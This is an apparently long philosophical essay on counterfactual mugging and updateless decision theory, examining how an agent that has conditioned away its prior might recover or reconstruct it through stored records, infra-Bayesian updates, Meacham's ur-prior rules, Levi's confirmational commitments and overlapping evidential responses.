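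Another commenter said that No-mega stops mattering once Omega has appeared, because the agent then knows which of them exists. The person who started the UDT thread asked why an agent that updates on meeting Omega shouldn't also update on the coin, and added that if the agent doesn't update, only the original prior counts. Dropping No-mega on the evidence is ordinary conditioning, and the same step would also drop heads.

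A better defence of paying is that muggers were more probable than anti-muggers to begin with. One commenter replying to Caspian argued that "I see Omega" is much more likely than "I see Omega, and No-mega is also watching to see what I do", and that a reversed No-mega, who rewards payers, is about as likely as the original, so the two roughly cancel out. This may well be right, but it is a claim about the prior, and an agent that has lost its prior can't check it from its posterior.

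Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) illustrates the difficulty with a prior that gave a 50 percent chance to being born in "Lizard World", where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to act on updated beliefs. An updateless agent with this prior refuses to pay Omega on Earth, even long after it has seen that there are no such lizards. Demski notes that readers supply the usual 50–50 prior themselves, since they are told only that the coin landed tails.

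A comment on the LessWrong copy of the essay objects that strange priors can mislead ordinary Bayesians too. For example, someone might avoid apples for life because they have a high prior that God rewards this after death. But that belief lasts only because nothing in life counts against it. A conditioning agent stops being influenced by Lizard World once evidence rules it out, but an updateless agent doesn't. The updateless agent therefore needs a prior that was sensible even about worlds it now knows aren't real.

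### Should ruled-out worlds count at all?

A refuser can reject the whole calculation on the grounds that the agent knows the coin landed tails, so the second part of V describes worlds that don't exist. Meacham calls this argument circular because it assumes the standard rule of maximising expected utility according to current beliefs.

His reply works against a refuser who relies on that rule, but the refuser needs only the principle that one shouldn't choose an act that is worse in every world that might be actual. Refusing leaves the agent with $100 more in every such world, so even someone who thinks expected utility is a bad guide, and who looks only at the worst thing that could still happen, would refuse. Meacham's rule violates this principle, so he has to reject the principle, which is much harder to give up than a formula for expected utility.

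Meacham could say that the principle also begs the question, but he says his own rule is justified to the extent that it gives intuitively correct prescriptions. The dispute is therefore about cases, and only some of them favour him. In Satan's Apple, for example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, over two minutes. Each piece is worth having, but she will be expelled from Eden if she takes infinitely many. Standard theory tells her to accept each piece, so she takes them all and is expelled, whereas Meacham's rule lets her stop.

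Other cases favour the refuser. Suppose a predictor has put $1,000 in one transparent box, and has put a million dollars in a second transparent box only if she expects the agent to take that box alone. The evidential form of Meacham's rule tells the agent to leave the $1,000 even though it can see what both boxes contain. The rule also tells an alcoholic to go to her favourite bar, even if she expects to drink once she is there, because going and not drinking is the best plan. Meacham lists both results as counterintuitive.

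Satan's Apple doesn't do much to support paying Omega, because Eve follows the standard theory and is actually expelled from Eden, whereas the person who refuses to pay Omega has lost nothing in the actual world.

Defenders of paying can answer with a game in which refusing does cost money in the actual world. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would also have paid on the other side. An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 either way, and one that always refuses ends up with nothing. But an agent that has conditioned on tails can still find a reason to pay in this game. If it thinks it would act the same way on both sides, paying now is evidence that the $10,000 is coming. An evidential decision theorist can act on that evidence without giving heads any weight, but a causal decision theorist can't, which is a serious problem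 for those who refuse on causal grounds. The game doesn't show that anyone should pay in the original one, where no money is coming on tails.

I think the best case for refusing rests on what the agent wants. Demski's *Coherent Care* (2026), an essay largely sympathetic to updateless choice, allows that an agent may refuse because "it wants its utility in the real world, not some other one". Before the toss, such an agent would gladly commit to paying, because heads might be the real world. Afterwards it knows that tails is the real one. Wishing it had been committed doesn't make its refusal a mistake. Meacham quotes Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who say that rational agents who can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations. *On Functional Decision Theory* similarly argues that if a predictor rewards an irrational choice, the people who make that choice will get rich, but it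 is still irrational.

Meacham responds that excusing agents because they couldn't bind themselves only amounts to saying that they would have done better in some other situation. He is right that the excuse doesn't remove the refuser's disadvantage, which is uncomfortable but doesn't make the refuser incoherent. Before the toss, it would have paid up to $4,950 to bind itself, and it has to accept that its later self will undo a plan it still thinks was good.

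*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a version of the game in which Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week. The ratio of prize to payment never changes, so an agent whose prior favoured paying once should keep paying forever. Demski suspects that many people who would pay in the first week would feel foolish by the hundredth, having paid $10,000 in total.

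*Coherent Care* also gives an argument for paying, based on judging a decision procedure by how well it does on average when placed in the problem. Agents that pay do better by that measure. But the problem doesn't specify a prior, so an updateless procedure has to supply one, which Demski calls "a real cost". Causal and evidential decision theories need only the agent's present state. Refusing is therefore the only answer that an agent can calculate once it has overwritten its prior, but this isn't evidence that refusing is right.

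### Acting on a range of priors

An agent that wants to choose updatelessly but doesn't know its prior can compare the acts under every prior it might have had. If one act is best under all of them, the agent can choose it without knowing which prior it actually had.

If the agent has only its posterior, requiring all the candidate priors to agree will never lead it to pay Omega. One candidate is the posterior itself (t = 1), and under that candidate paying loses $100. The same holds for any choice with fixed payoffs. The candidates can't all favour an act that the posterior ranks lower, because the posterior is one of them.

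The card game in *Embedded Agency* is an exception because its payoffs change with the prior. Suppose high cards have probability p, and Alice and Bob both start from that number. If Alice hides every card, Bob says p and she loses p² dollars. If she shows her low cards, she loses a dollar whenever the card is high, so she loses p dollars on average. Since p² is smaller than p whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1, hiding is better for all those priors, and the two policies tie at 0 and 1. Alice could therefore see a low card, forget how likely it had been, and still know that the updateless choice is to hide it, as long as she knows that Bob started from the same number.

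With fixed payoffs, a little outside information can settle the choice. If the agent facing Omega learns that its prior for heads was at least 5 percent, paying is the better choice under every remaining candidate prior. In the game with the anti-mugger, the agent doesn't need the individual values of m, a and t, the probability of tails, as long as it knows that m exceeded a by more than one hundredth of t.

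Suppose instead that the agent can only narrow its prior for heads to somewhere between 0.001 and 0.3. At one end of the range, paying has an ex ante value of −$89.90, and at the other it is worth $2,930. The candidates disagree, and the usual rules for such cases disagree as well:

- Averaging the candidates favours paying under most weightings. If only the two extremes are in play, the agent would have to put more than 97 percent of the weight on 0.001 before refusing came out ahead.
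- Choosing the act with the better worst case favours refusing, which is worth $0 under every candidate.
- Minimising the largest possible regret favours paying. A mistaken payment costs at most $89.90 by the true prior, while a mistaken refusal could forgo $2,930.

Averaging needs weights, which amount to a prior over priors that the agent has to get from somewhere. The worst-case rule needs no weights, but Grünwald and Halpern show in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) that it can recommend one thing before an observation and another afterwards, even without a predictor. Suppose an agent must guess whether Y is 0 or 1 after seeing X. It knows that Y = 1 has probability 2/3, but has no idea how X and Y are connected. Before the agent looks at X, the worst-case rule says to guess 1. The agent can already predict that the rule will stop preferring that guess once it has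 seen X, because whichever value X takes, the probability of Y = 1 could then be anything from 0 to 1.

In everyday choices, an agent that has lost its prior can compare the acts under one candidate prior at a time. All the candidates lead to the same posterior, so they rank the acts the same way whenever the acts don't affect the ruled-out worlds. In counterfactual mugging, the candidates rank the acts differently, so the agent has to pick a decision rule or regard both acts as permissible.

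*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* discusses letting the agent's hypotheses bargain over a policy instead of averaging over them. In a single mugging, bargaining produces no agreement to pay, because paying brings no benefit under the tails hypothesis. The essay also describes designers who want an AI to act on the human prior and have narrowed it down to two candidates. An AI that gave each candidate half the weight forever might do something disastrous according to the correct one, so the designers should want it to find out which is correct. An agent unsure of its own old prior has the same reason to look for evidence of what it used to believe before it settles on any weights.

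## Stored records of the earlier prior

An agent can recover its earlier prior much more easily if it stored some record of it before conditioning. The fullest record is the whole prior, kept with a list of everything the agent has learned since. The agent can then calculate its posterior whenever it needs one, without overwriting the prior. This record works for any later choice, including ones the agent did not foresee, even if its preferences change. It also takes the most storage, because the agent keeps every number that conditioning would have erased.

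The agent could instead work out its policy in advance and store only that. For counterfactual mugging, it would store one instruction, to pay if the coin lands tails and Omega asks, and it could follow this without using any probabilities. But an agent can't store an instruction for a game it has never heard of, and Nesov stipulates that the agent had not heard of this one. Meacham avoids the problem by defining a "comprehensive strategy", which assigns an act to every possible combination of beliefs, utilities and options. That works as a definition, but no one could write such a strategy down. Even 20 yes-or-no observations can come out in more than a million ways, and a full policy needs an entry for each. An agent that keeps only its instructions also can't correct them if it later finds a mistake in the arithmetic behind them.

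A much smaller record is the single number P(E), the prior probability of the evidence. The agent updates it by multiplying it by the probability of each new piece of evidence given the earlier evidence. If E had probability 0.5, and F had probability 0.2 given E, then after learning both the agent stores 0.1. It can keep the same information by skipping the rescaling step when it conditions. The woman who found drawers 3 and 4 empty would then leave drawers 1 and 2 at 0.4 and 0.3 rather than rescale them to 4/7 and 3/7. She can search just as well with these weights, since only their ratio matters, and their sum gives her t, which is 0.7. She knows that the other 0.3 belonged to drawers 3 and 4, but not how she had divided it between them.

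Knowing t is enough in the simple mugging, but not when there may also be an anti-mugger. If the agent knows only that tails had probability 0.5, the policy of paying could have been worth anything from −$5,050 (if the remaining probability was all on the anti-mugger) to $4,950 (if it was all on the mugger).

The agent can settle that case without storing the split. All it needs from the ruled-out worlds is what they contributed to the ex ante value of each policy. Call this contribution B(π) for a policy π, and let u(w, π) be the utility the policy earns in world w. The ex ante value is then

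V(π) = [the sum of P(w) × u(w, π) over the worlds in E] + B(π).

The first part uses the weights that the agent left unrescaled, and the second is a stored constant. In counterfactual mugging, the tails world keeps its weight of 0.5. The heads world contributed 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 to paying and nothing to refusing. So

paying: 0.5 × (−100) + 5,000 = 4,950

refusing: 0.5 × 0 + 0 = 0.

These are the values the agent would have calculated before the toss.

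The agent can easily update the constants as evidence comes in. Suppose tails had probability 0.5, the mugger 0.3 and the anti-mugger 0.2. The agent first learns that there is no anti-mugger, and records −2,000 for paying. Then it learns that the coin landed tails, which rules out the mugger, and adds 3,000. The constant for paying is now 1,000, so paying is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 1,000 = $950, as it was under the full prior. Even after ruling out a thousand worlds, the agent would store only one constant per policy.

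The agent calculated the constants for particular policies, using particular utilities, so they can't help with an option it had not considered. If Omega announces that the coin landed tails and only then explains the game, an agent that conditions at once will have stored no constant for paying, because it didn't yet know it would be asked to pay. An agent that had stored P(E) could still calculate the constant from Omega's explanation, which makes P(E) more useful than the constants for a surprise like Nesov's, even though it is a cruder record.

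### The infra-Bayesian update

The update rule in infra-Bayesianism, a framework Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, includes this kind of bookkeeping. They wanted a theory for agents whose surroundings are too complicated for them to model exactly. Their agent can hold a set of several probability distributions without assigning probabilities to which of them is right, which is called Knightian uncertainty. It judges each policy by its worst expected value across the set.

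Each member of the set is a pair, (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor that starts at 1, and b is a constant that starts at 0. The pair values a policy at λ times its expected payoff under μ, plus b. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the update as

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)),

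where L is 1 in worlds compatible with the observation and 0 in the others, and g is the payoff. The first entry keeps the surviving worlds at their old weights. The second adds the expected payoff from the worlds that the observation has just ruled out. Afterwards the agent shifts and rescales the whole set to a standard range.

The worst-case rule makes the constant matter here even when no one is predicting anything. The framework's developers illustrate this with an agent that sees a fair coin land and then calls "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, it earns 1 for calling what it sees and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 0.5 whatever it calls if the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads it earns 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads". Always calling "tails" is worth 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. Calling what it sees is worth 1 in the first and 0.25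 in the second, so always calling "tails" has the better worst case.

After the coin lands heads, an agent that forgets the other branch sees that either call could earn 1 or 0, so it no longer has a reason to stick to its plan. If it instead carries forward what it would have earned on tails, 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second, it gets the original totals again and calls "tails". Keeping those values fixes the inconsistency that Grünwald and Halpern found in the worst-case rule, which can recommend one thing before an observation and another after it.

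To handle a predictor such as Omega, the agent also considers one environment for each prediction Omega might have made, and assumes that contradicting the prediction would bring an enormous reward. An agent that chooses by the worst case then ignores the cases in which Omega is wrong, because they are never the worst. With a reward of $1 million, the calculation after the coin lands tails is as follows.

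| Environment | Constant b | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omega predicted payment | 5,000 | 4,950 | 505,000 |
| Omega predicted refusal | 0 | 500,000 | 0 |
| Worst case | | 4,950 | 0 |

The agent pays. The final rescaling doubles both worst cases, to 9,900 and 0, and doesn't affect their order.

The gap of 5,000 survives because both environments belong to one set, and the shift in the last step subtracts the smallest constant in that set, here 0. If the agent had treated each row as a separate set and standardised it alone, it would have subtracted 5,000 from the first row and lost the advantage of paying. The same thing happens to any infra-Bayesian agent whose set has only one member. Aryal and colleagues note that its update reduces to ordinary conditioning, so it forgets its prior as an ordinary Bayesian agent does.

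Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learning agent and ran it on four kinds of problem, none of which was counterfactual mugging. On the first, two slot-machine arms with fixed odds, an agent with a single pair (λμ, b) matched a Bayesian agent exactly. In the second, an unknown and possibly hostile process reset the odds at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for one arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. The agent ignored past rewards and always pulled the second arm, because its guaranteed average was higher, at 0.4. The third was Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent took only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, which is the best policy. But it knew the whole set-up from the start, and its observations did not change its measures.

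In the fourth problem, the better-paying arm might also be a trap that occasionally took away 1,000. Most worlds had the trap. A Bayesian agent that had given the trap a prior of 0.01 hit it in 65 percent of runs, compared with 4 percent for the infra-Bayesian agent. In a setting where traps were rare, the infra-Bayesian agent gave up a median of 39.6 in reward because of its caution, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian. This is the only one of the four problems in which the agent learns while holding more than one pair, so the stored constants could have affected a choice only here. The experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of general caution. The agent also never had to give up money for a branch it knew to be unreal. The argument that the update solves the problem of lost priors therefore still rests on the mathematics.

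### Risks borne but not realised

Economists had already debated whether a person's choices may depend on what did not happen. Some people's preferences cannot be calculated by adding up a separate value for each possible world, as expected utility can. Critics argued that such people would abandon their own plans halfway through. Machina (1989) responded to this criticism in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*.

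In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, so she ought to toss again. She replies that he has had his chance. Machina argues that a risk someone has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but can still be relevant.

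The mother's reply depends on remembering the odds of the first toss and who would have received the treat if it had gone the other way. From these she can work out that tossing again whenever Abigail wins would give Abigail only a 0.25 chance over the whole procedure and Benjamin 0.75, instead of the even lottery she wanted. If she forgets them, she'll think another toss is fairer than handing the treat over. A stored constant like B(π) would not be enough for her, because she isn't adding up expected utilities.

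Machina's argument shows that considering unrealised branches need not be a mistake, but it gives little support to paying Omega. Nothing the mother does now changes what would have happened if Benjamin had won the toss. An expected utility maximiser could ignore that branch, and she considers it only because she cares how the chances were shared. The agent facing Omega is an ordinary expected utility maximiser, so it has no such reason. Someone who refuses to pay Omega can also agree with everything the mother says. The mother can care that Benjamin had a fair chance because that is a fact about the actual world, whereas no one in the actual world ever had the $10,000.

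### When the record is uncertain

Records can be wrong, so an agent that finds a note of its old prior has to decide how far to trust it. Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* discusses a story by Frank Arntzenius in which the guardians of Shangri-La toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveller arrives by the mountains or by the sea. If the traveller comes by sea, the guardians replace the memory of the journey with one of the mountains. Every traveller therefore remembers the mountains and should be only 50 percent confident that the memory is real. Similarly, a note that records a prior of 0.5 for heads is no evidence of the agent's old prior if the agent would have found the same note whatever that prior had been.

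Old behaviour may be better evidence. The agent might find a receipt showing that it once paid 5 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads. If it was betting to make money, its prior for heads was at least 0.05, which is all it needs to know for the simple mugging.

Meacham gives two versions of his rule, and they treat uncertainty about the record differently. In both, the agent performs the act that belongs to the comprehensive strategy with the highest "cohesive expected utility". In the first version, this is

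the sum over worlds w of ic(w : s) × iu(w),

where s is the strategy, ic stands for the agent's initial credences, and iu for its initial utilities. (A credence is a degree of belief, and ic(w : s) is the initial credence in w on the supposition that the agent follows s, which one can read causally or evidentially.) The second version is

the sum over candidates i of cr(icᵢ) × [the sum over worlds w of icᵢ(w : s) × u(w)].

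Here cr(icᵢ) is how confident the agent now is that its initial credences were icᵢ, and u is its present utility function.

In the first version, the right act depends on what the initial credences actually were, even if the agent cannot find out what they were. An agent relying on a forged note could do its best and still act wrongly. The second version avoids this problem. Meacham points out that it has the same form as standard decision theory, whose prescriptions depend only on current credences, current utilities and available acts.

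Suppose the agent is 70 percent confident that its old prior gave heads 0.5, and 30 percent confident that it gave heads 0.001. The weight for heads is

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.3503,

and paying is worth 10,100 × 0.3503 − 100, or about $3,438. Averaging the policy's values under the two candidates, as the formula does, gives the same answer. At these stakes a very doubtful record will do. The agent should pay as long as it is at least 2 percent confident in the 0.5. If Omega asked for $5,000, 0.3503 would only just clear the threshold of one third. Someone 66 percent confident in the 0.5, instead of 70, should refuse.

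The second version has a weakness that this example doesn't show. Its weights are the agent's current credences, which the toss itself may have changed. Suppose the agent once took its prior for heads from a label that gave the coin's true chance of heads. It has forgotten the label, and before the toss it is 50 percent confident that the number was 0.5 and 50 percent confident that it was 0.001, so the average is 0.2505. The coin then lands tails, which is about twice as likely if the chance of heads is 0.001 as if it is 0.5. The agent's confidence that the number was 0.5 therefore falls to about one third, and the average falls to about 0.167.

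If Omega asks for $2,500, the threshold is 0.2. By this rule, the policy of paying was worth about $631 before the toss and is worth about −$407 afterwards. So the agent drops a plan it had approved, which the rule was meant to prevent. It could keep to the plan by using the weights it had before the toss, but it would need a record of them.

It is also unclear which credences count as initial. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the agent's first credences rather than, say, its last. The literal reading also fails for an agent built after the toss and given the result from the beginning. Its first credences put heads at zero, so under the first version of the rule it should refuse. No record could help, because the agent never had an earlier prior. Meacham prefers to read "initial" as the credences the agent should have if it had no evidence (its ur-prior), and also mentions Dennis Whitcomb's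 suggestion to use those of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. On either reading, a record of the agent's actual credences is at best indirect evidence of the right prior.

### Whether past credences have any authority

Even if a perfect record tells the agent exactly what it used to think, some philosophers deny that its earlier opinions should carry any special weight. Hedden argues that rationality applies to a person at a moment, a "time-slice", and that earlier and later slices of one person are related much as two different people are. He defends two principles. Under Synchronicity, the attitudes you ought to have now do not depend directly on your attitudes at other times. Under Impartiality, your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes should play the same role as your beliefs about other people's. Sarah Moss has defended a similar view.

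One of Hedden's arguments uses a teletransporter that destroys a traveller in New York and creates two exact duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original traveller. Hedden thinks we can work out what each duplicate should believe from its evidence without settling that dispute. But if people had to bring their beliefs into line with their own earlier credences, we would first have to know whether the traveller's credences were the duplicates' own. His other main argument is that being rational means responding sensibly to one's own perspective, which no longer includes past opinions one has forgotten.

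Hedden also rejects conditioning, because it is a rule that ties present beliefs to past ones. Its defenders reply with a betting argument. In Hedden's version, someone has a credence of 0.5 in E and 0.75 in H given E, but will move to 0.65 in H on learning E. A bookmaker can offer this person bets before and after the news that each look favourable at the time but together lose $5 however things turn out, in return for a penny or two. Hedden compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose sensibly and both end up worse off. No one infers that the prisoners were irrational, and he thinks we should judge one person's earlier and later selves the same way.

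Hedden's paper is about belief, but *Against dynamic consistency*, by DiGiovanni, uses the same idea to argue against updateless choice. It treats the agent before the toss and the agent after it as different decision-makers with different evidence, and argues that the later one should do what is best from its own perspective. The earlier agent may bind the later one if it can, but forming an intention doesn't do that, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it. On this view, a stored policy only tells the later agent that a different agent would have liked it to pay.

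DiGiovanni illustrates this with Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a traveller stranded in the desert only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him once they reach the city. In a variant, the traveller's mother, who cares about her child's survival as much as the child does, meets them in the city, and the harmless driver demands that she burn $5. It is hard to see why she should. The comparison may not persuade someone who would pay the driver, because they can reply that the mother should also burn the money if the rescue had depended on a prediction of what she would do. DiGiovanni allows that it might be reasonable to convince oneself beforehand that updateless choice is rational.

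Easwaran and Stern's *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence* takes a middle position. It starts with David Christensen's example of a husband who thinks the chance of rain is 25 percent and a wife who thinks it is 50 percent. A bookmaker who bets with each of them is certain to take $1 from the couple, yet no one thinks spouses must agree about the weather. Easwaran and Stern accept that there is no general duty to agree with one's past self either. They argue that a group, whether of people or of time-slices, is under pressure to cohere whenever its members share something they value and can coordinate. The time-slices of one person usually meet both conditions. Members who can't share all their information should be as coherent as they can, which seems the right advice for someone with a partly legible record.

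This answers Hedden on the bets, because both slices would be better off by their own standards if neither had accepted. It helps much less with counterfactual mugging, because once the coin has landed tails, the later slice gains nothing from any arrangement in which it pays. The slices in Nesov's version also could not have coordinated, since the earlier one had never heard of the game.

Other critics defend rules that span time by arguing that thinking takes time. Podgorski, in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, holds that such rules govern processes and, understood this way, survive Hedden's arguments. Hlobil (2015), in *There Are Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, argues that there are norms for reasoning, which concern how to change one's attitudes over time. Both replies may well succeed, but the standard norm for reasoning from evidence is conditioning, which sets the credence in heads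 to zero. To defend paying Omega, one must also claim that the earlier credences should keep guiding action after the agent has properly revised them.

If the time-slice principles are extended from belief to action, they count against Meacham's two versions in different ways. The first violates Synchronicity because what the agent should do depends directly on its past credences. The second satisfies Synchronicity because it uses only present beliefs. But if "initial credences" means the agent's own early opinions, the second version violates Impartiality, because the agent gives its guesses about those opinions a role that it doesn't give its guesses about anyone else's. This objection doesn't apply if "initial credences" means the credences that anyone with no evidence ought to have, since those are not the agent's past opinions.

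## Standing rules for responding to evidence

An agent with no record of its old credences may still have views about what to believe given evidence other than its own. For example, an agent that knows a coin landed tails can still judge how likely heads is for someone who hasn't seen the coin. If the agent has a rule that covers every body of evidence, it can apply the rule to less evidence than it now has and get a probability for heads without remembering its old credences.

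### Levi's confirmational commitments

The philosopher Isaac Levi built such a rule into his theory of belief. In *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?* (1999), he describes an agent as having a state of full belief, which is everything it treats as settled, and a *confirmational commitment*. This is a function that gives, for each possible state of full belief, the credences the agent should have. For example, it might commit the agent to a credence of 0.5 in heads while the toss is unsettled, and to 0 once the agent fully believes that the coin landed tails.

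Levi requires these credences to fit together. If the agent adds y to a state of full belief K, the credences for "K and y" must be the credences for K conditioned on y. Levi (2007) points out in *Probability Logic and Logical Probability* that the credences for the weakest state, in which the agent takes nothing relevant for granted, therefore determine all the others. Those credences are a prior, so an agent that still has its commitment hasn't lost its prior.

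Levi distinguishes this requirement, which applies at a single time, from two rules about change:

- *Temporal credal conditionalization*: if the agent moves from K to "K and y", its later credences should be its earlier ones conditioned on y.
- *Inverse temporal credal conditionalization*: if the agent moves from "K and y" to K, its earlier credences should be its later ones conditioned on y.

Both rules hold if the agent keeps the same commitment throughout. An agent with only the forward rule could never give up anything it fully believed, which Levi compares to the Bush administration's resolve to stay the course.

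Every candidate prior in the mixture theorem satisfies the inverse rule, so only the commitment determines which one an agent should adopt when it gives up a belief.

The agent facing Omega has no reason to stop believing that the coin landed tails. It needs to consult its commitment about a state of belief it isn't in. Levi allows for this in *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View*, where an agent considers what its credences should have been in a weaker state of full belief.

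But an agent can have a commitment, in Levi's sense, without being able to consult it. Rudolf Carnap had described a similar function as a permanent disposition of a mature reasoner. Levi's commitment is an undertaking, more like a promise, and it can bind an agent that lacks the memory or computing power to fulfil it. He recommends that such agents seek therapy, retraining or "prosthetic devices". For an agent that has overwritten its prior, the obvious device would be a written record of that prior, but the agent doesn't have one.

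Levi also thinks agents may revise their commitments for good reasons. An agent that has done so since the toss will recover the prior its present commitment supports, which may differ from its original prior. If the old commitment gave heads a probability of 0.001 and the new one gives it 0.5, the agent will pay Omega even though refusing was better under its old prior.

Levi thinks a revision can be justified, for example, when two people with different commitments begin an inquiry together. He suggests that they adopt a weaker commitment that permits every probability function either of them permitted and, on his view, the averages of these functions. If one gave heads a probability of 0.001 and the other 0.3, their shared commitment permits every value from 0.001 to 0.3. The payment threshold falls within that range, so a rule that covers every body of evidence may still not determine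 what to do.

### Three readings of an ur-prior

Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, surveys rules of the form

cr(·) = up(·|E),

where E is the agent's current evidence, cr its credences and up its ur-prior. Under such a rule, the agent conditions the ur-prior afresh each time instead of conditioning its most recent credences. If it learns that a fair coin landed heads and then forgets, its credence in heads returns to 0.5. Ordinary conditioning would leave it certain of heads for good.

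Philosophers disagree about what the ur-prior is. Meacham distinguishes three readings, each with a "bare" version and a "loaded" version that adds further rational constraints, such as matching credences to known chances.

Identifying the ur-prior with the agent's initial credences doesn't help an agent that has forgotten them. Some agents never had any, such as Meacham's example of one that has always existed. In the loaded version, the agent uses the rational function that best fits its initial credences, but Meacham says someone still needs to work out how to measure fit.

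On what Meacham calls the functional reading, an ur-prior is any function that yields the agent's credences at every time when conditioned on its evidence at that time. There may be more than one. In a footnote, Meacham notes that many functions fit if the agent gives some world a credence of zero at all times. He later describes an agent that has always had E as evidence. If any function fits this agent's credences, then for every x above 0 and up to 1, some function with up(E) = x also fits. This is the mixture theorem again, with x in place of t. For an agent built after the toss and told the result at once, the ur-prior of heads could be 0.5, 0.001 or any other number between 0 and 1.

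The footnote should add that this freedom exists only if the agent's evidence excluded the world at every time. If at some time the evidence did not exclude the world but the agent still gave it probability zero, any function that fits must also give it probability zero.

An agent that existed before the toss can rule out more candidates, because its ur-prior must also fit the credences it had then. If it gave heads 0.5, its ur-prior must assign heads 0.5 conditional on the evidence it had at that time. But the agent has to know what those credences were. The loaded version also excludes some candidates, but it helps here only if its extra constraints apply to the worlds that the evidence has ruled out.

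On the last reading, the ur-prior represents the agent's current *evidential standards*, roughly what it finds plausible apart from any evidence. These standards depend only on the agent's present state of mind and could consist of its dispositions to form beliefs, its opinions about what it ought to believe, its intentions, or some more basic attitude. Meacham considers the loaded version of this reading especially promising. This is also the only reading on which an agent without records has something to consult.

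Evidential standards can change, which Meacham counts as an advantage. Someone who comes to care more about simplicity and less about unification may reasonably change their mind about which of two theories to prefer without new evidence. But if an agent's standards have changed since the toss, its prior can't be recovered from its current standards, just as it can't be recovered from a revised commitment.

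### Recovering a prior from overlapping responses

Suppose the agent's standards are its dispositions, and it knows how it would respond to each of various bodies of evidence if that were all the evidence it had. Whether these responses determine a prior depends on how those bodies of evidence overlap.

If pieces of evidence E₁, …, Eₘ are mutually exclusive, an agent's responses to them, Q₁, …, Qₘ, don't determine their prior probabilities. For any positive weights t₁, …, tₘ that sum to one, the prior t₁Q₁ + … + tₘQₘ gives each Eᵢ probability tᵢ, and conditioning it on Eᵢ yields Qᵢ. An agent that would be certain of heads on learning heads, and certain of tails on learning tails, could therefore have started with a probability of 0.5 for heads or 0.001.

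Overlapping evidence can fix the weights. Take three worlds with prior probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. On learning that the actual world is 1 or 2, the agent would give world 1 probability a and world 2 probability 1 − a. On learning that it is 2 or 3, the agent would give world 2 probability b and world 3 probability 1 − b. Suppose a and b are both strictly between 0 and 1. Conditioning preserves ratios, so

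p₁/p₂ = a/(1 − a) and p₂/p₃ = b/(1 − b).

World 2 appears in both ratios, which links world 1 to world 3:

p₁ : p₂ : p₃ = ab : (1 − a)b : (1 − a)(1 − b).

The three terms on the right sum to 1 − a + ab. Dividing each by this sum gives the only prior that produces both responses.

For example, let world 1 be tails, world 2 heads with the usual mugger, and world 3 heads with the anti-mugger. If the agent learned only that there is no anti-mugger, it would give tails 5/8 and the mugger 3/8. If it learned only that the coin landed heads, it would give the mugger 3/5 and the anti-mugger 2/5. The formula gives the ratio 3/8 : 9/40 : 6/40, which rescales to probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With these probabilities, paying is worth $950, as before.

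The overlap must include a world with positive probability. If a were 1, world 2 would have a prior of zero, and the responses would not determine the ratio of world 1's prior to world 3's.

The same reasoning works for any finite number of worlds. Two worlds are linked if some response gives both of them positive probability. Each link fixes the ratio of the two worlds' priors, and multiplying the ratios along a chain of links gives the ratio between the worlds at its ends. If chains connect all the worlds with positive prior probability, the responses determine the whole prior. If those worlds fall into m separate groups, the agent needs m − 1 more numbers to recover the prior, because it could scale the probabilities in each group up or down together without changing any response. A world that none of the evidence includes forms a group of its own.

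Statisticians face a similar problem when they assemble a joint distribution from conditional ones. *The Space of Compatible Full Conditionals is a Unimodular Toric Variety* credits Gelman and Speed (1993) with addressing when the result is unique. *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions* (2026) uses chains of ratios to test whether a joint distribution exists. For one to exist, the ratios around every closed loop must multiply to 1.

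An agent's dispositions can fail this test. The responses above commit the agent to odds of 5 to 2 in favor of tails over the anti-mugger if it learns only that there is no mugger. If it would instead treat these two worlds as equally likely, no prior produces all three responses, and the agent has to give one of them up.

| Response given up | Tails | Mugger | Anti-mugger | Ex ante value of paying |
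| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To "there is no mugger" | 1/2 | 3/10 | 1/5 | $950 |
| To "there is no anti-mugger" | 2/7 | 3/7 | 2/7 | $1,400 |
| To "the coin landed heads" | 5/13 | 3/13 | 5/13 | −$1,577 |

Whether the agent should pay depends on which response it abandons. A loaded rule would direct the agent to the rational prior that best fits its dispositions, but several priors may fit equally well. Meacham shows that every formulation of such a rule then has a drawback. The rule may let the agent switch between the tied priors from one occasion to the next, leave it unable to correct past errors, or favour one of the priors for no apparent reason.

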